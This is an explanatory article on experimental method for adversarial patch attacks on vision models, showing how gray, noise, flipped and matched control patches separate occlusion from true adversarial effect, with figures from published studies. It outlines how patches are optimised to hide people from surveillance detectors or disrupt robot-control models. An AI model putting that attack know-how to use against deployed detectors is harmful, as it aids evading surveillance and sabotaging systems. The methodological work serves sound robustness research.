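# Control patches for telling adversarial effects from occlusion in patch attacks on vision models

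## How a patch can lower confidence without being adversarial

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make a vision model fail. Attackers can print the patch on a sticker, a board or a shirt, so it can also work in front of a camera. A person holding such a board may disappear from a surveillance system's output because the printed pattern exploits the model, or because the board covers part of their body. In the second case, the model would have missed them whatever the board showed.

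Experimenters tell these explanations apart with a control patch, which has the same size and position as the adversarial patch but was not optimised against the model. It can be a square of random noise or plain gray. If the model detects the person behind the gray square but not behind the printed pattern, the pattern caused the failure. If the gray square alone prevents detection, the model may be unable to recognise someone with so much of their body covered.

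### Classifiers, detectors and confidence

An image classifier gives every class it knows a confidence score from 0 to 1. The scores add up to 1, and the class with the highest score becomes the label for the whole image. In *Adversarial Patch*, the paper that introduced the attack, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana and a notebook on a table. The classifier VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with a confidence of 0.97. After they put a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with a confidence of 0.99, which left at most 0.01 for "banana".

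An object detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a confidence. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) attacks YOLOv2, a detector that divides the image into a grid and predicts five boxes for each cell. Each box has a position, a size, a score for each class and an "objectness" score, the probability that the box contains any object.

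Most of those boxes frame nothing of interest, so the operator sets a detection threshold, the confidence below which the detector reports no object. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 removes a person from the list of detections, while a much larger fall, from 0.90 to 0.55, does not. There is no standard threshold. Thys and colleagues used 0.4, while *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) uses 0.5 for detectors with a fixed list of classes and 0.3 for detectors that search for a text description.

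A box must also be in the right place. Experiments usually measure this with intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by their combined area. Many require an IoU of at least 0.5. Suppose a person's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, a board hides the legs, and the detector frames only the top 90 rows. The overlap is 9,000 pixels, the combined area is 20,000, and the IoU is 0.45. This counts as a miss, even though the detector may have been quite confident about the part of the person it framed.

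For a whole set of images, researchers report recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its reported boxes that are correct. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall as the threshold changes gives a curve, and the area under it is the average precision (AP) for one class. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. In practice the choice of threshold still affects mAP, because boxes below it are left out of the curve. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, tested the detector YOLOv3 on photographs with no patch and got an mAP of 55.4% at a threshold of 0.001, 50.3% at 0.1 and 40.9% at 0.5.

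Some recent models don't report a confidence score. Liang and colleagues tested five compact vision-language models, which answer a written request such as "detect all people" with just the coordinates of a box, so an experimenter can only record whether the box lands on the target.

### How an attacker makes a patch

Pasting a patch replaces pixels. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, write the operation in a form equivalent to this:

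x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here x is the clean image, δ is the pattern, m is a mask with the value 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The image is unchanged outside the patch. Inside the patch, the formula multiplies the original pixels by zero, so their content is lost for every possible δ. Older attacks that add faint noise to the whole image (x′ = x + δ) leave the object visible.

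An attacker usually needs access to the model's internals to find a harmful δ. Thys and colleagues started with a patch of random pixels, pasted it onto people in a set of photographs and ran the detector. They then computed how a small change in each patch pixel would change the detector's score, adjusted the pixels to lower the score, and repeated the process, keeping the detector's weights fixed. In each round they randomly varied the patch's rotation, scale, brightness, contrast and noise so that it would still work when printed and filmed.

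The quantity to push up or down depends on the model. Brown and colleagues wanted a classifier to answer "toaster" in any scene, and looked for the patch

δ̂ = arg max E[log Pr(ŷ | A(δ, x, l, t))]

where ŷ is the class the attacker wants, A pastes patch δ onto image x at location l after a transformation t such as a rotation, and E is the average over images, locations and transformations. Thys and colleagues got their strongest patch by minimising the highest objectness score in the image, with two smaller terms added to keep the colours printable and the pattern smooth. A patch made for a classifier does not simply carry over. *DPatch* (2018) reports that the toaster patch failed against Faster R-CNN, a detector that locates candidate objects before it classifies them. To fool such a model the attacker has to disturb many candidate boxes, where a classifier offers a single label to overturn.

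The random pixels at the start of the procedure are in effect a control patch. They hide part of the person, so they may lower the detector's score before optimisation begins. Only later changes in the score can be attributed to the optimiser.

### On the target or beside it

*Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) distinguishes a "local" patch, which has to overlap the object it is meant to hide, from a "global" patch, which can go anywhere in the scene. Lee and Kolter built a global patch in 2019 that took up less than a tenth of the image. Pasted at random locations, it cut YOLOv3's mAP from 55.4% to 13.8% at the lowest threshold, a larger drop than covered objects can explain.

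A local patch can lower confidence through its pattern or by covering part of the object. Schack and colleagues attached printed adversarial squares to household objects and measured YOLOv5's confidence. A 7 cm square lowered confidence from 0.781 to 0 for a cup and from 0.704 to 0.192 for a picture of a person. An 11 cm square lowered it from 0.915 to 0.134 for a tennis racket. But a 7 cm square covers much of a cup, and comparing confidence with and without the adversarial patch cannot show how much of the drop came from the pattern and how much from occlusion. Making the patch larger usually strengthens an attack, but it also hides more of the object. Schack and colleagues recognised this problem and used a patch of random noise to check their results.

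An experimenter also cannot assume that covering part of an object has little effect on detection. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) says that covering objects usually causes a small drop in performance. That is probably right for a small patch on a large object, but much depends on what the patch covers. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) found that unoptimised patterns did far less harm on one set of images than on another, and suggests that this was because the patterns in the first set lay inside the person's outline and left the edges visible. In Woo and Lee (2026), *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, a random pattern pasted on car roofs in overhead images cut mAP from 56.22% to 20.01%.

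Moving the patch off the object reduces this problem but does not always remove it. Woo and Lee also pasted strips of random pattern on the ground around the cars, and mAP still fell, to 27.28%. The strips left the cars visible but covered their surroundings, which the detector apparently uses too. Lee and Kolter remark that DPatch patches, once limited to valid colours, were only marginally more effective than a random image. Those patches lowered mAP from 55.4% to 39.6%, so a random image presumably lowered it somewhat too.

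### Three conditions and an identity

The remedy is to measure the same object three times. In the clean condition there is no patch. In the control condition the control patch is in place, and in the adversarial condition the adversarial patch takes its position. Write C, K and A for the three confidence readings. Then

C − A = (C − K) + (K − A)

The left side is the total drop in confidence. On the right, C − K is the occlusion effect, the confidence lost when an unoptimised patch covers part of the object. K − A is the adversarial effect, the further loss when the optimised patch replaces the unoptimised one.

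In two invented cases, confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.20. In one, a person wears a small patch, and in the other, a cup is behind a large patch.

| | Clean | Control | Adversarial | Total drop | Occlusion effect | Adversarial effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, small patch | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Cup, large patch | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The adversarial effect accounts for 93% of the drop in confidence for the person, while occlusion accounts for 86% of the drop for the cup. At a detection threshold of 0.5, the control patch alone makes the detector miss the cup. Without the control, an experimenter would report the same result for both.

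The same subtraction works on recall or mAP. Thys and colleagues used random noise as their control and measured a recall of 100% on clean images, 87.14% with noise and 26.46% with their best patch. The clean figure is 100% because they treated the detector's own output on those images as the truth. The best patch lowered recall by 73.54 points, of which 12.86 are occlusion and 60.68 are adversarial. They also optimised a patch against the class score alone, which left recall at 77.58%. Of that 22.42-point drop, 12.86 points also appear with noise, so the pattern adds only 9.56.

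Woo and Lee's roof-patch results are harder to interpret. Their mAP was 56.22% on clean images, 20.01% with the random control and 5.98% with an optimised patch, so the control accounts for 36.21 of the 50.24 points lost, or 72%. These mAP figures conflict with Woo and Lee's conclusion that the optimised patterns, rather than simple occlusion, caused most of the loss. Their objectness scores support the conclusion better. The control reduced the average score by 29.06% and the optimised patch reduced it by 72.59%, so the pattern accounts for about 60% of the reduction. The share of the effect attributed to the pattern can therefore depend on which output the experimenter measures, even with the same patches and images.

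The identity holds for any value of K, because K cancels out. Its interpretation can still be wrong, because it assumes that the control patch hides as much of the object as the adversarial patch and has no other effect on the model. If the control covers less of the object, K is too high, and some of the effect of occlusion is counted as adversarial. If the control disturbs the model in other ways, K is too low, and the attack looks weaker than it is. Unoptimised patches can do this. For example, in *Detect and Suppress* (2026), an ordinary picture of a robot gripper lowered a robot-control model's success rate more than an optimised patch did.

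### Why the split matters

Assessing the threat from a patch requires knowing what an attacker needs, which depends on why the patch lowers confidence. If nearly all of the drop is occlusion, as with the cup, the attacker needs only a sheet of cardboard and no knowledge of the model. If nearly all of it is adversarial, the attacker needs the right pattern, which usually means access to the model or a similar one. Unlike plain cardboard, that pattern may stop working when the model or the lighting changes. The patches made by Thys and colleagues transferred poorly to detectors built very differently, such as Faster R-CNN, and Schack and colleagues found that their local patch was weaker under some colours of light.

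Occlusion can also distort comparisons between models. Liang and colleagues point out that a gray square over the middle of a person tends to hurt the models that draw the tightest boxes, because a tight box loses overlap with the true box once the centre is covered, while a loose one keeps enough to pass the IoU test. Ranking models by raw failures would therefore penalise the more precise ones. To avoid this, they score each model only on images where it still finds the person behind the gray square.

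The control reading indicates how much confidence a defence can be expected to recover. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) describes a method that covers one part of the image after another, so that some versions hide the patch completely and the classifier's answer should be correct. Covering the patch removes the pattern but does not bring back the part of the object behind it. In the invented cases, a defence that blanked out the patch perfectly could be expected to raise confidence to about 0.85 for the person and about 0.30 for the cup. A tester who compared the cup's result with the clean reading of 0.90 would call the defence a failure, although it had removed the whole adversarial effect. A tester could make the opposite mistake with a model retrained on partly covered objects, and call the retraining a successful defence against the pattern. The model's confidence under the adversarial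 patch may rise because it handles occlusion better, while the pattern still lowers confidence as much as before.

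## Choosing the control patch

The adversarial effect K − A depends on which control patch is used to measure K. Every control should hide the same part of the object as the adversarial patch. It may share nothing else with that patch, or it may also share its contrast, its recognisable content, or even its optimised pixels in a different order. If both patches have a property and the adversarial one still does more harm, that property alone cannot explain the difference. A control that closely resembles the adversarial patch therefore rules out more explanations, but it is also more likely to be slightly adversarial itself.

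In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) optimised patches of 250 by 150 pixels, roughly the proportions of a torso, scaled them onto every person in a set of photographs and measured AP for people. They ran four controls through the same test: random pixels, plain gray, the single colour most harmful to YOLOv2, and a crop from Georges Seurat's painting *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte*, which looks much like their best patch. The table gives AP in percent for four of their eight detectors. The two versions of Faster R-CNN differ in the image features they use.

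| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN (R50-C4) | Faster R-CNN (R50-FPN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 81.6 | 78.7 | 82.2 |
| Random noise | 52.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 | 59.8 |
| Plain gray | 48.0 | 65.6 | 45.9 | 50.0 |
| Most harmful colour | 48.5 | 64.8 | 46.5 | 51.4 |
| Seurat painting | 43.4 | 62.6 | 47.9 | 51.6 |
| Optimised against YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 21.5 |

On YOLOv2, the optimised patch lowered AP by 52.9 points. The adversarial effect is 41.3 points with noise as the control, 37.3 with gray and 32.7 with the painting, so the pattern accounts for most of the drop with all three controls. On R50-C4, the pattern accounts for most of the drop (55%) if the control is noise, but less than half (43%) if it is gray.

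### Plain gray, black or white

A plain patch shares only its size, position and outline with the adversarial patch. If the adversarial patch does more harm than the plain one, covering the object does not fully explain the harm. However, any busy pattern might have done as much harm as the adversarial one.

Even this simple control can overturn a result. Wu and colleagues optimised one patch to hide people and another to hide horses, then pasted each onto objects of 20 classes. The horse patch lowered AP for horses from 84.5% to 27.9%, but a plain gray patch lowered it further, to 22.7%. Gray lowered AP more than the horse patch did in ten of the 20 classes. The person patch lowered AP more than gray did in all 20, so its effect on other classes was not just occlusion.

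A plain control can also test a specific guess about occlusion. When Wu and colleagues photographed people holding printed posters, FCOS was the easiest detector to fool. FCOS estimates how close each pixel lies to the centre of an object, so they suggested a poster might work by hiding the centre of the person. Their control posters, one of them white, also hid the centre but did not fool FCOS, which counts against that explanation.

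The exact shade seems to matter little. Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, used a white patch and found no significant difference when they tried other colours. They attacked YOLOv3 and built the control into their success rate, which is the average over all images of

max(0, 1 − N_adv / N_white)

where N_adv is the number of objects the detector finds with the adversarial patch in the image and N_white the number it finds with a white patch in the same place. If it finds eight objects with the white patch and two with the adversarial patch, the image scores 0.75. Objects that the white patch already hides drop out of the count. Their standard patch covered under 6% of the image and did not have to touch an object, so their finding about colour may not hold for a patch that covers someone's chest.

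*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, from January 2026, placed its patches on people and averaged the control results over 11 shades of gray instead of choosing one. Each patch was half as wide as the shorter side of the person's box. The AP of the detector YOLOv10 fell from 0.59 on clean images to 0.52 with gray patches, with a standard deviation below 0.01. The paper scores every attack by how far AP drops from its value with gray patches, not from its value on clean images. In one experiment, with a series of patches and retrained detectors, the average drop was 0.10. It would have been 0.06 or 0.07 larger if measured from clean images.

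The same paper also shows why experimenters should measure the control again for each model. After training on all earlier adversarial patches, some detectors became better at finding partly covered people. Their AP with gray patches reached 0.54, although their clean AP was slightly lower than before. Liang and colleagues also run the gray control separately for each model.

### Random noise

Random noise has contrast and fine detail, which a plain patch lacks. An adversarial patch that does more harm than noise is not succeeding merely because it is a busy, unfamiliar texture. Thys and colleagues put their noise control through the same random transformations as the optimised patches. Besides the patches aimed at objectness and at the class score, they optimised one against the product of the two:

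| Patch | Recall | Points below noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.14% | – |
| Lowers the class score | 77.58% | 9.56 |
| Lowers objectness × class score | 39.31% | 47.83 |
| Lowers objectness | 26.46% | 60.68 |

A single comparison between "adversarial" and "random" would have hidden how much depends on the optimiser's goal.

How well a noise patch controls for occlusion depends on where it is placed. In *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples*, McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser (2020) placed patches of 100 by 100 pixels on a person or within 25 pixels of one and recorded YOLOv3's mean confidence. On the 32 images used for training, it was 0.904 with no patch, 0.901 with noise and 0.189 with the trained patch. On three further images, it was 0.978, 0.989 and 0.297. A square of random pixels on or near a person was therefore not enough to hide that person, but because some of the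 patches lay beside the person, we can't tell from these averages how noise over someone's chest would affect detection.

*Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022) describes a patch that makes YOLO give a car a chosen wrong label. In a camera test on the hoods of two toy cars, the printed patch succeeded in 95.9% of cases, and printed noise of the same size and shape succeeded in 3.7%. A low figure for noise is expected when success requires a particular wrong label, because covering part of a car may make a detector miss it but will seldom make the detector mistake it for one chosen object.

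Noise did more harm in an experiment on robots. In *RefCloth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested π0 and π0.5, two vision-language-action models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. These models output movements, so the measure is whether the robot completes its task. They pasted patches from EDPA, an existing attack, into the camera images and tested noise patches at the same coordinates. In 400 trials per condition, π0 succeeded 359 times with no patch, 290 with noise and 197 with the optimised patches. The counts for π0.5 were 376, 346 and 273. Noise alone therefore accounts for 43% of the successes π0 lost and 29% of those π0.5 lost.

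A noise patch is busier than a plain one, but it did less harm on all eight detectors in the tests by Wu and colleagues, by 4.0 to 9.8 points of AP. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a research programme on hidden backdoors in AI models, reports a similar result from tests that filled a patch with black, uniform noise or a sign from outside the model's list of classes. In the foreground, black did the most harm of the three at every size. In the background, neither black nor noise had any effect, perhaps because the model processed them as part of the background. The optimised content had the strongest effect everywhere. An experimenter who runs only a noise control may therefore overstate the adversarial effect, and adding a plain patch takes little extra work.

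Noise is also a weak match for an optimised patch because it loses more contrast at a distance. Optimisers often include a smoothness penalty, which gives the patch blobs and broad shapes, while each pixel in random noise is independent of the next. If pixel values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their standard deviation is about 0.29, and averaging blocks of 5 by 5 pixels reduces it to about 0.06. A distant camera therefore records printed noise as nearly plain gray, while larger shapes keep their contrast. If the adversarial patch then does more harm, this may be because its contrast is still visible.

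### The most harmful single colour

Another solid colour might do more harm than gray. Wu and colleagues' GREY++ control uses the single RGB value most powerful against YOLOv2. Finding that value means adjusting three numbers, whereas their full patch has 112,500 (250 × 150 pixels with three colour values each). If the full patch does more harm than GREY++, a well-chosen colour alone cannot explain the result. GREY++ does not rule out that a simple pattern, such as stripes or two colours side by side, would do as much harm as the full patch.

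GREY++ is a borderline control patch, because choosing its colour is a small optimisation against the model. It is best reported alongside an ordinary grey control, as the most that an attacker could achieve with a single colour.

In practice, searching for the most powerful colour gained nothing. The colour it found, GREY++, left YOLOv2 with an AP of 48.5%, against 48.0% for gray, and did less harm than gray on seven of the eight detectors. Wu and colleagues chose GREY++ for use against YOLOv2 and do not explain why it did slightly less harm there than gray. They may have selected it with a measure other than AP, or the half-point difference may be chance. A search is more likely to be worthwhile where colour helps identify the object, as it does for a red stop sign.

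### An ordinary picture

An ordinary picture used as a control patch has shapes, edges and content that a model may recognise. This kind of control is especially useful when an attacker wants one particular wrong answer. Brown and colleagues used a photograph of a toaster as the control for their "toaster" patch. A gray square would have been a weak control, because hiding part of an image rarely makes a classifier answer "toaster". A photograph of a toaster might, because "toaster" is a reasonable label for an image that contains a large one.

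Brown and colleagues inserted the optimised patches and the toaster photograph at random places in 400 images for each patch size. In their published curves, the photograph did far worse than the optimised patches, so those patches were not succeeding simply by adding a toaster to the scene. But this control used only one photograph, and a clearer or more typical picture might have come closer. Several pictures of the target class would make a stronger control.

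The Seurat painting let Wu and colleagues test whether a picture that looked like the optimised patch would work as well. The best patch against YOLOv2 seemed to contain people and umbrellas, as the painting does. The painting did more harm than gray on all four YOLO detectors and less harm than gray on all four versions of Faster R-CNN. So the look of the patch may explain a little of its effect on YOLO, but on YOLOv2 the optimised patch lowered AP by 32.7 points more than the painting did.

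"Similar-looking" is a human judgement, and a model may respond to features that people don't notice. A picture can also affect a model through its own content, as the robot gripper did in *Detect and Suppress*. If a picture does as much harm as the adversarial patch, the experimenter still needs a plain control to find out how much of that harm comes from occlusion.

### The picture from which optimisation started

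Optimisation can start from any picture. Pasting the original picture and then its optimised version onto the object gives a direct comparison, because the two differ only in what the optimiser changed.

Xue, He and colleagues (2020), in *3D Invisible Cloak*, optimised a patch that began as a picture of an orange teddy bear. They pasted it onto 602 people whom YOLOv2 had detected in the original photographs. The unoptimised patch hid 9.38% of them from the detector and the optimised patch hid 84.81%, so optimisation added 75.43 percentage points. They averaged the results over ten runs because the patch's size and rotation varied at random.

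The low success rate of the original picture also makes it unlikely that a picture of a teddy bear is enough to distract the detector from the person holding it. This matters because the most successful patches in their study looked like teddy bears, and YOLOv2 labelled them as such. One of the patches by Thys and colleagues, which started from random pixels, also came to resemble a bear.

The starting picture affects how strong the finished patch is. When Xue and colleagues started from ten images of random pixels, the finished patches hid 54.27% of people on average. When they started from orange pictures of 20 other kinds of object, success ranged from 42.90% to 82.76%. Each finished patch therefore needs its own starting picture as a control. If the optimiser started from noise or plain gray, the experiment already includes that control.

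The starting picture should also go through the same processing as the finished patch. Liu and colleagues checked this for Tex3D, an attack that changes the surface of an object in a simulated scene. Reapplying even an unchanged texture slightly alters the object's appearance. π0 succeeded in 148 of 160 trials with the original bowl, 154 with the original texture reapplied, and 151 with the optimised texture. For π0.5 the counts were 159, 159 and 158. The optimised texture had no apparent effect on success in this test.

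Comparing a patch before and after optimisation shows the total effect of optimisation but not which change did the harm. The optimiser may have raised the contrast or brightened the colours, and similar changes made without optimisation might have done some of the same harm. The problem is smaller when the attacker limits how far each pixel may move from its starting value, as Brown and colleagues did to disguise some of their patches. Without such a limit, the experimenter needs a control that matches the finished patch in colour and contrast.

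### The adversarial patch flipped or rotated

The simplest way to preserve those colours is to rearrange the adversarial patch itself. The idea is clearest in an experiment from *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), which used a different kind of attack. It added a faint pattern δ to a whole image, for instance to make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog. The experiment tested whether the pattern also misled people who saw the image for about a fifteenth of a second. More mistakes alone would not have shown that it did, because any added pattern makes an image harder to see.

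Their control was the same pattern turned upside down before they added it to the image. In an image with H rows, the flipped pattern is

δ_flip(i, j) = δ(H + 1 − i, j)

where i is the row and j the column. Every pixel value is still there, so the average, the range and the proportion of each colour are unchanged. Pixels that were neighbours are still neighbours, so the pattern is exactly as smooth or as rough as before. Random noise can have the same range of values, but if each pixel is independent it loses the relations between neighbours. The flip removes the match between pattern and image. A dark band that had blurred the edge of the cat's ear now falls somewhere else.

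On two classifiers not used to make the patterns, the attacks succeeded in 57% to 89% of cases, depending on the type of image, while the flipped patterns changed fewer than 1.5% of predictions. People also made more mistakes with the original patterns than with the flipped ones, which lower image quality could not explain. The difference was highly significant for pictures of pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and less so for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

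Flipping a patch changes the orientation of its features. It doesn't break a pixel-by-pixel match with the image, because the patch replaces the pixels beneath it. Wu and colleagues used a flipped patch to test whether any pattern with similar shapes and scales would defeat a detector. They printed their YOLOv2 patch as a poster and photographed people holding it upright and upside down at 15 locations. The upside-down poster did poorly at defeating the detector. They concluded that the patch probably exploits specialised behaviour the detector has learned, rather than a general weakness to that kind of texture.

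A flipped or rotated patch works as a control only if the patch was not trained to work in that orientation. *Patch Attack Invariance* (2021) compares patches trained with different ranges of rotation within the image plane. When training included no rotation, the better patches succeeded almost every time when upright, but their success fell as soon as they were rotated. Brown and colleagues advise keeping their printed toaster sticker within 20 degrees of upright. But many attackers add rotation during training. Thys and colleagues used rotations of up to 20 degrees either way, and *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* used up to 30.

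Turning the patch slightly does not make it a control, because it can still work as an attack. Schack and colleagues found that their local patch still worked relatively well at angles of up to 30 degrees. In the picture of a person, YOLOv5's confidence was 0.188 with the patch tilted 30 degrees in one direction and 0.192 with it upright. A half-turn is usually a better choice because it is well outside the range of angles used in most training, and a rectangular patch still covers exactly the same area. With a quarter-turn, the area stays the same only if the patch is square. Left-right mirroring is riskier, because people and cars look much the same in a mirror and developers often train detectors on mirrored images.

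If the flipped patch does much less harm than the original, the colours, contrast and smoothness of the pattern cannot explain the difference. If it does nearly as much, the result is ambiguous, because the texture may be harmful whatever its orientation, or the optimised features may still work when flipped.

### Scrambled, blurred and recoloured patches

Scrambling a patch changes it more than flipping does. Shuffling single pixels keeps the proportion of each colour but destroys every shape. Shuffling blocks of the patch keeps the texture inside each block but loses the larger arrangement. Varying the block size can help show the scale at which the harmful structure lies.

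Shuffling blocks also creates edges where unrelated pieces meet. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) tests the effect of these edges on whole images shuffled in grids of different sizes. The test overlays only the two-pixel-wide seams from the shuffled image on the original. The paper attributes the loss of accuracy mainly to the broken spatial structure, not to the seams. The same check would suit a scrambled adversarial patch. If the intact patch still works with the seams drawn over it, the new edges are not what weakened the scrambled version.

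Other changes keep the arrangement and remove one property at a time. McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser slightly blurred whole images with a 3 by 3 pixel filter. With their trained patch in place, the blur raised mean confidence from 0.189 to 0.817, and on images without the patch confidence stayed at 0.904. The blur preserved the patch's colours and general layout, so most of the harm came from fine detail. However, they had trained the patch without a smoothness penalty, and a patch with broader shapes would probably still work after such a blur.

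*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* does the reverse and changes the colours of its patterns, which consist of flat cells in a few colours, like camouflage. When the experimenters kept the cells but swapped in a different set of colours, the patches did about as little harm as the reference patterns, so the shapes alone were not enough. The original colours alone may not have been enough either, because the swap also changed the contrast between neighbouring cells.

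### Noise matched to the attack

For some attacks, a flipped or rotated copy of the patch cannot serve as the control. *RefCloth* optimises a pattern on a tablecloth beneath the objects a robot handles. During optimisation, Liu and colleagues rotated the pattern by up to 180 degrees in either direction and mirrored it half the time, so turning the finished cloth around would probably produce another working attack.

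They made new random cloths instead and matched them to the attack on three measures. Δ is the difference between a patterned cloth and the plain one at each pixel. The random cloths had the same root mean square, √(mean of Δ²), which measures overall contrast (37.5 on a scale of 0 to 255), and the same largest difference (64). Their total variation, the average difference between neighbouring pixels, was within 3.8% of the attack's. The table shows how often the robot completed its task in 400 trials for each cloth and model.

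| Scene | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No cloth | 89.75% | 94.00% |
| Plain cloth | 75.75% | 92.75% |
| Matched random cloth (mean of three) | 56.00% | 86.42% |
| Optimised cloth | 13.25% | 49.00% |

Compared with the plain cloth, the optimised pattern lowered π0's performance by 62.50 percentage points. Random cloths lowered it by 19.75 points, leaving 42.75 attributable to the particular arrangement the optimiser found. For π0.5, the optimised pattern lowered performance by 43.75 points and the random cloths by 6.33. Patterned controls therefore did more harm than a plain one here, whereas Wu and colleagues found that noise did less harm than gray.

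Matching the control's contrast to that of the adversarial patch also matters. Liu and colleagues tried a random cloth with a lower root mean square contrast of 24, and π0 succeeded in 62.5% of trials. Using that cloth as the control would have overstated the effect of the optimised arrangement by 6.5 percentage points. For π0.5, the lower-contrast cloth gave almost the same result as the matched ones.

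Matched noise rules out, as explanations, only the properties the experimenter matched. Two patterns can have equal contrast and smoothness but differ in their colour combinations or in the size of their largest shapes. Random patterns also vary, so one sample may be unusually harmless or harmful. The three random cloths left π0 with similar success rates of 53.50%, 56.75% and 57.75%, which shows that the result did not depend on one unusual sample.

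### Which control to use

For a patch meant to hide an object, a sensible minimum is a plain gray patch and a second control that matches the attack's contrast. A patch meant to produce a particular wrong answer also needs a third control, an ordinary picture of that answer.

| Control | What it shares with the attack beyond size and place | What a difference rules out | What it leaves open | When to use it |
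|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gray, black or white | Nothing but the outline | Covering the object is enough | Any pattern might work | Always |
| Random noise | Contrast and fine detail | Any busy texture is enough | Smoothness, larger shapes, particular colours | When optimisation started from noise, or as a second simple control |
| Most harmful single colour | A choice made to harm the model | A well-chosen colour is enough | Simple patterns of several colours | When colour helps to identify the object |
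| Ordinary picture | Shapes and recognisable content | Showing such a picture is enough | Other pictures, and features people don't notice | When the attack aims at one wrong answer or resembles something familiar |
| Starting picture | Everything the optimiser left unchanged | The original picture was already harmful | Which of the optimiser's changes did the harm | When optimisation started from a real picture or had to stay close to one |
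| Flipped or rotated patch | All pixel values and relations between neighbours | Colours, contrast and smoothness are enough | Features that work in both orientations | When training did not include that flip or rotation |
| Scrambled patch | All pixel values, and local texture if the blocks are large | Colours, or local texture, are enough | New edges between blocks | When the scale of the harmful structure is in question |
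| Matched noise | The statistics the experimenter chose to match | Those statistics are enough | Every property left unmatched | When the attack works at any rotation |

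## Giving the control the same conditions as the attack

The control and attack conditions should differ only in the pixels of the patch. Even a well-chosen control patch can give a misleading K if the experimenter pastes it at a different size from the attack patch, prints it on glossier paper or films it an hour later, because K − A then includes the effect of the size, the paper or the light.

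### Pasting both patches into the same images

This is easiest in a digital test, because software can repeat every step exactly.

1. Choose the images first, and use all of them in the clean, control and adversarial conditions.
2. For each image, fix the position of the patch and its size relative to the target.
3. Draw the random changes (rotation, scale, brightness) once per image, save them, and apply them to both patches.
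4. Paste both patches at the same resolution, then resize and compress the images with the same settings.
5. Repeat the control condition with several independent noise samples, using the saved draws each time.

Position determines which part of the object the control hides and can also affect whether the attack works. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) optimised some patches for one image and one position. Moving such a patch by a single pixel made the classifier return to its original answer with high confidence. A small error in placing the adversarial patch could therefore obscure a real adversarial effect.

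The third step matters because the random changes can be large. Lee and Kolter varied the side of their patch from 80 to 120 pixels, so its area ranged from 6,400 to 14,400 pixels. With separate random draws, the control might cover less than half as much of an image as the adversarial patch. They also multiplied the patch's brightness by a factor between 0.4 and 1.6, so one patch could be four times as bright as the other.

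Over many images these differences average out, but they make the result less precise. The variance of the difference is

Var(K − A) = Var(K) + Var(A) − 2 Cov(K, A)

and shared draws raise the covariance, because a large, bright patch tends to affect both readings in the same direction. Suppose each reading has a standard deviation of 0.10. If K and A vary independently, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.14. If shared draws give them a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 0.06. Without that correlation, the experimenter would need five times as many images for the same precision.

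Using several noise samples matters most when the noise is coarse. A patch of 240 by 240 pixels contains 57,600 independent values if every pixel is random, but only 900 if the noise comes in blocks of 8 by 8. Two fine samples have much the same effect on a model, but two coarse ones may have their darkest areas in different places. Three to five samples are a reasonable start, and the results should include both the mean and the spread across samples.

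### Filming both patches from the same place

In a physical test, both patches need the same printer and paper, or the same screen. The camera, distance and angle should also stay the same, with exposure, focus and white balance locked. A camera on automatic exposure darkens the whole picture, including the person, when a bright patch comes into view.

Focus needs particular care. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) reports that adding the same value to every colour channel of a patch left its success rate almost unchanged, while blurring its texture clearly lowered the rate. If the adversarial recordings are slightly out of focus, the attack will look weaker than it is.

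Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) held most of these conditions fixed in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*. They used life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities and showed the patches on a digital screen in a laboratory with controlled lighting. A cut-out keeps its pose, and the screen can switch patches without moving. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees above or below.

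For each frame, they took the highest detection score that the model gave to any box, then averaged these values over the frames:

S(p) = (1/F) Σ_f max_b s(f, b)

Here p is the patch, F is the number of frames, and s(f, b) is the score of box b in frame f. The overall score falls only if the model loses confidence in every box, so a second person in the background could keep it high whatever the patch did. The average also hides how often the model misses the target, since scores of 0.9 in half the frames and 0.1 in the other half give the same average as 0.5 in every frame.

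Their baselines were a black screen and a screen of random noise. A black screen still covers whatever is behind it, so it is a plain control patch rather than a clean condition. To measure the occlusion effect as well, an experimenter would have to film the cut-out without the screen.

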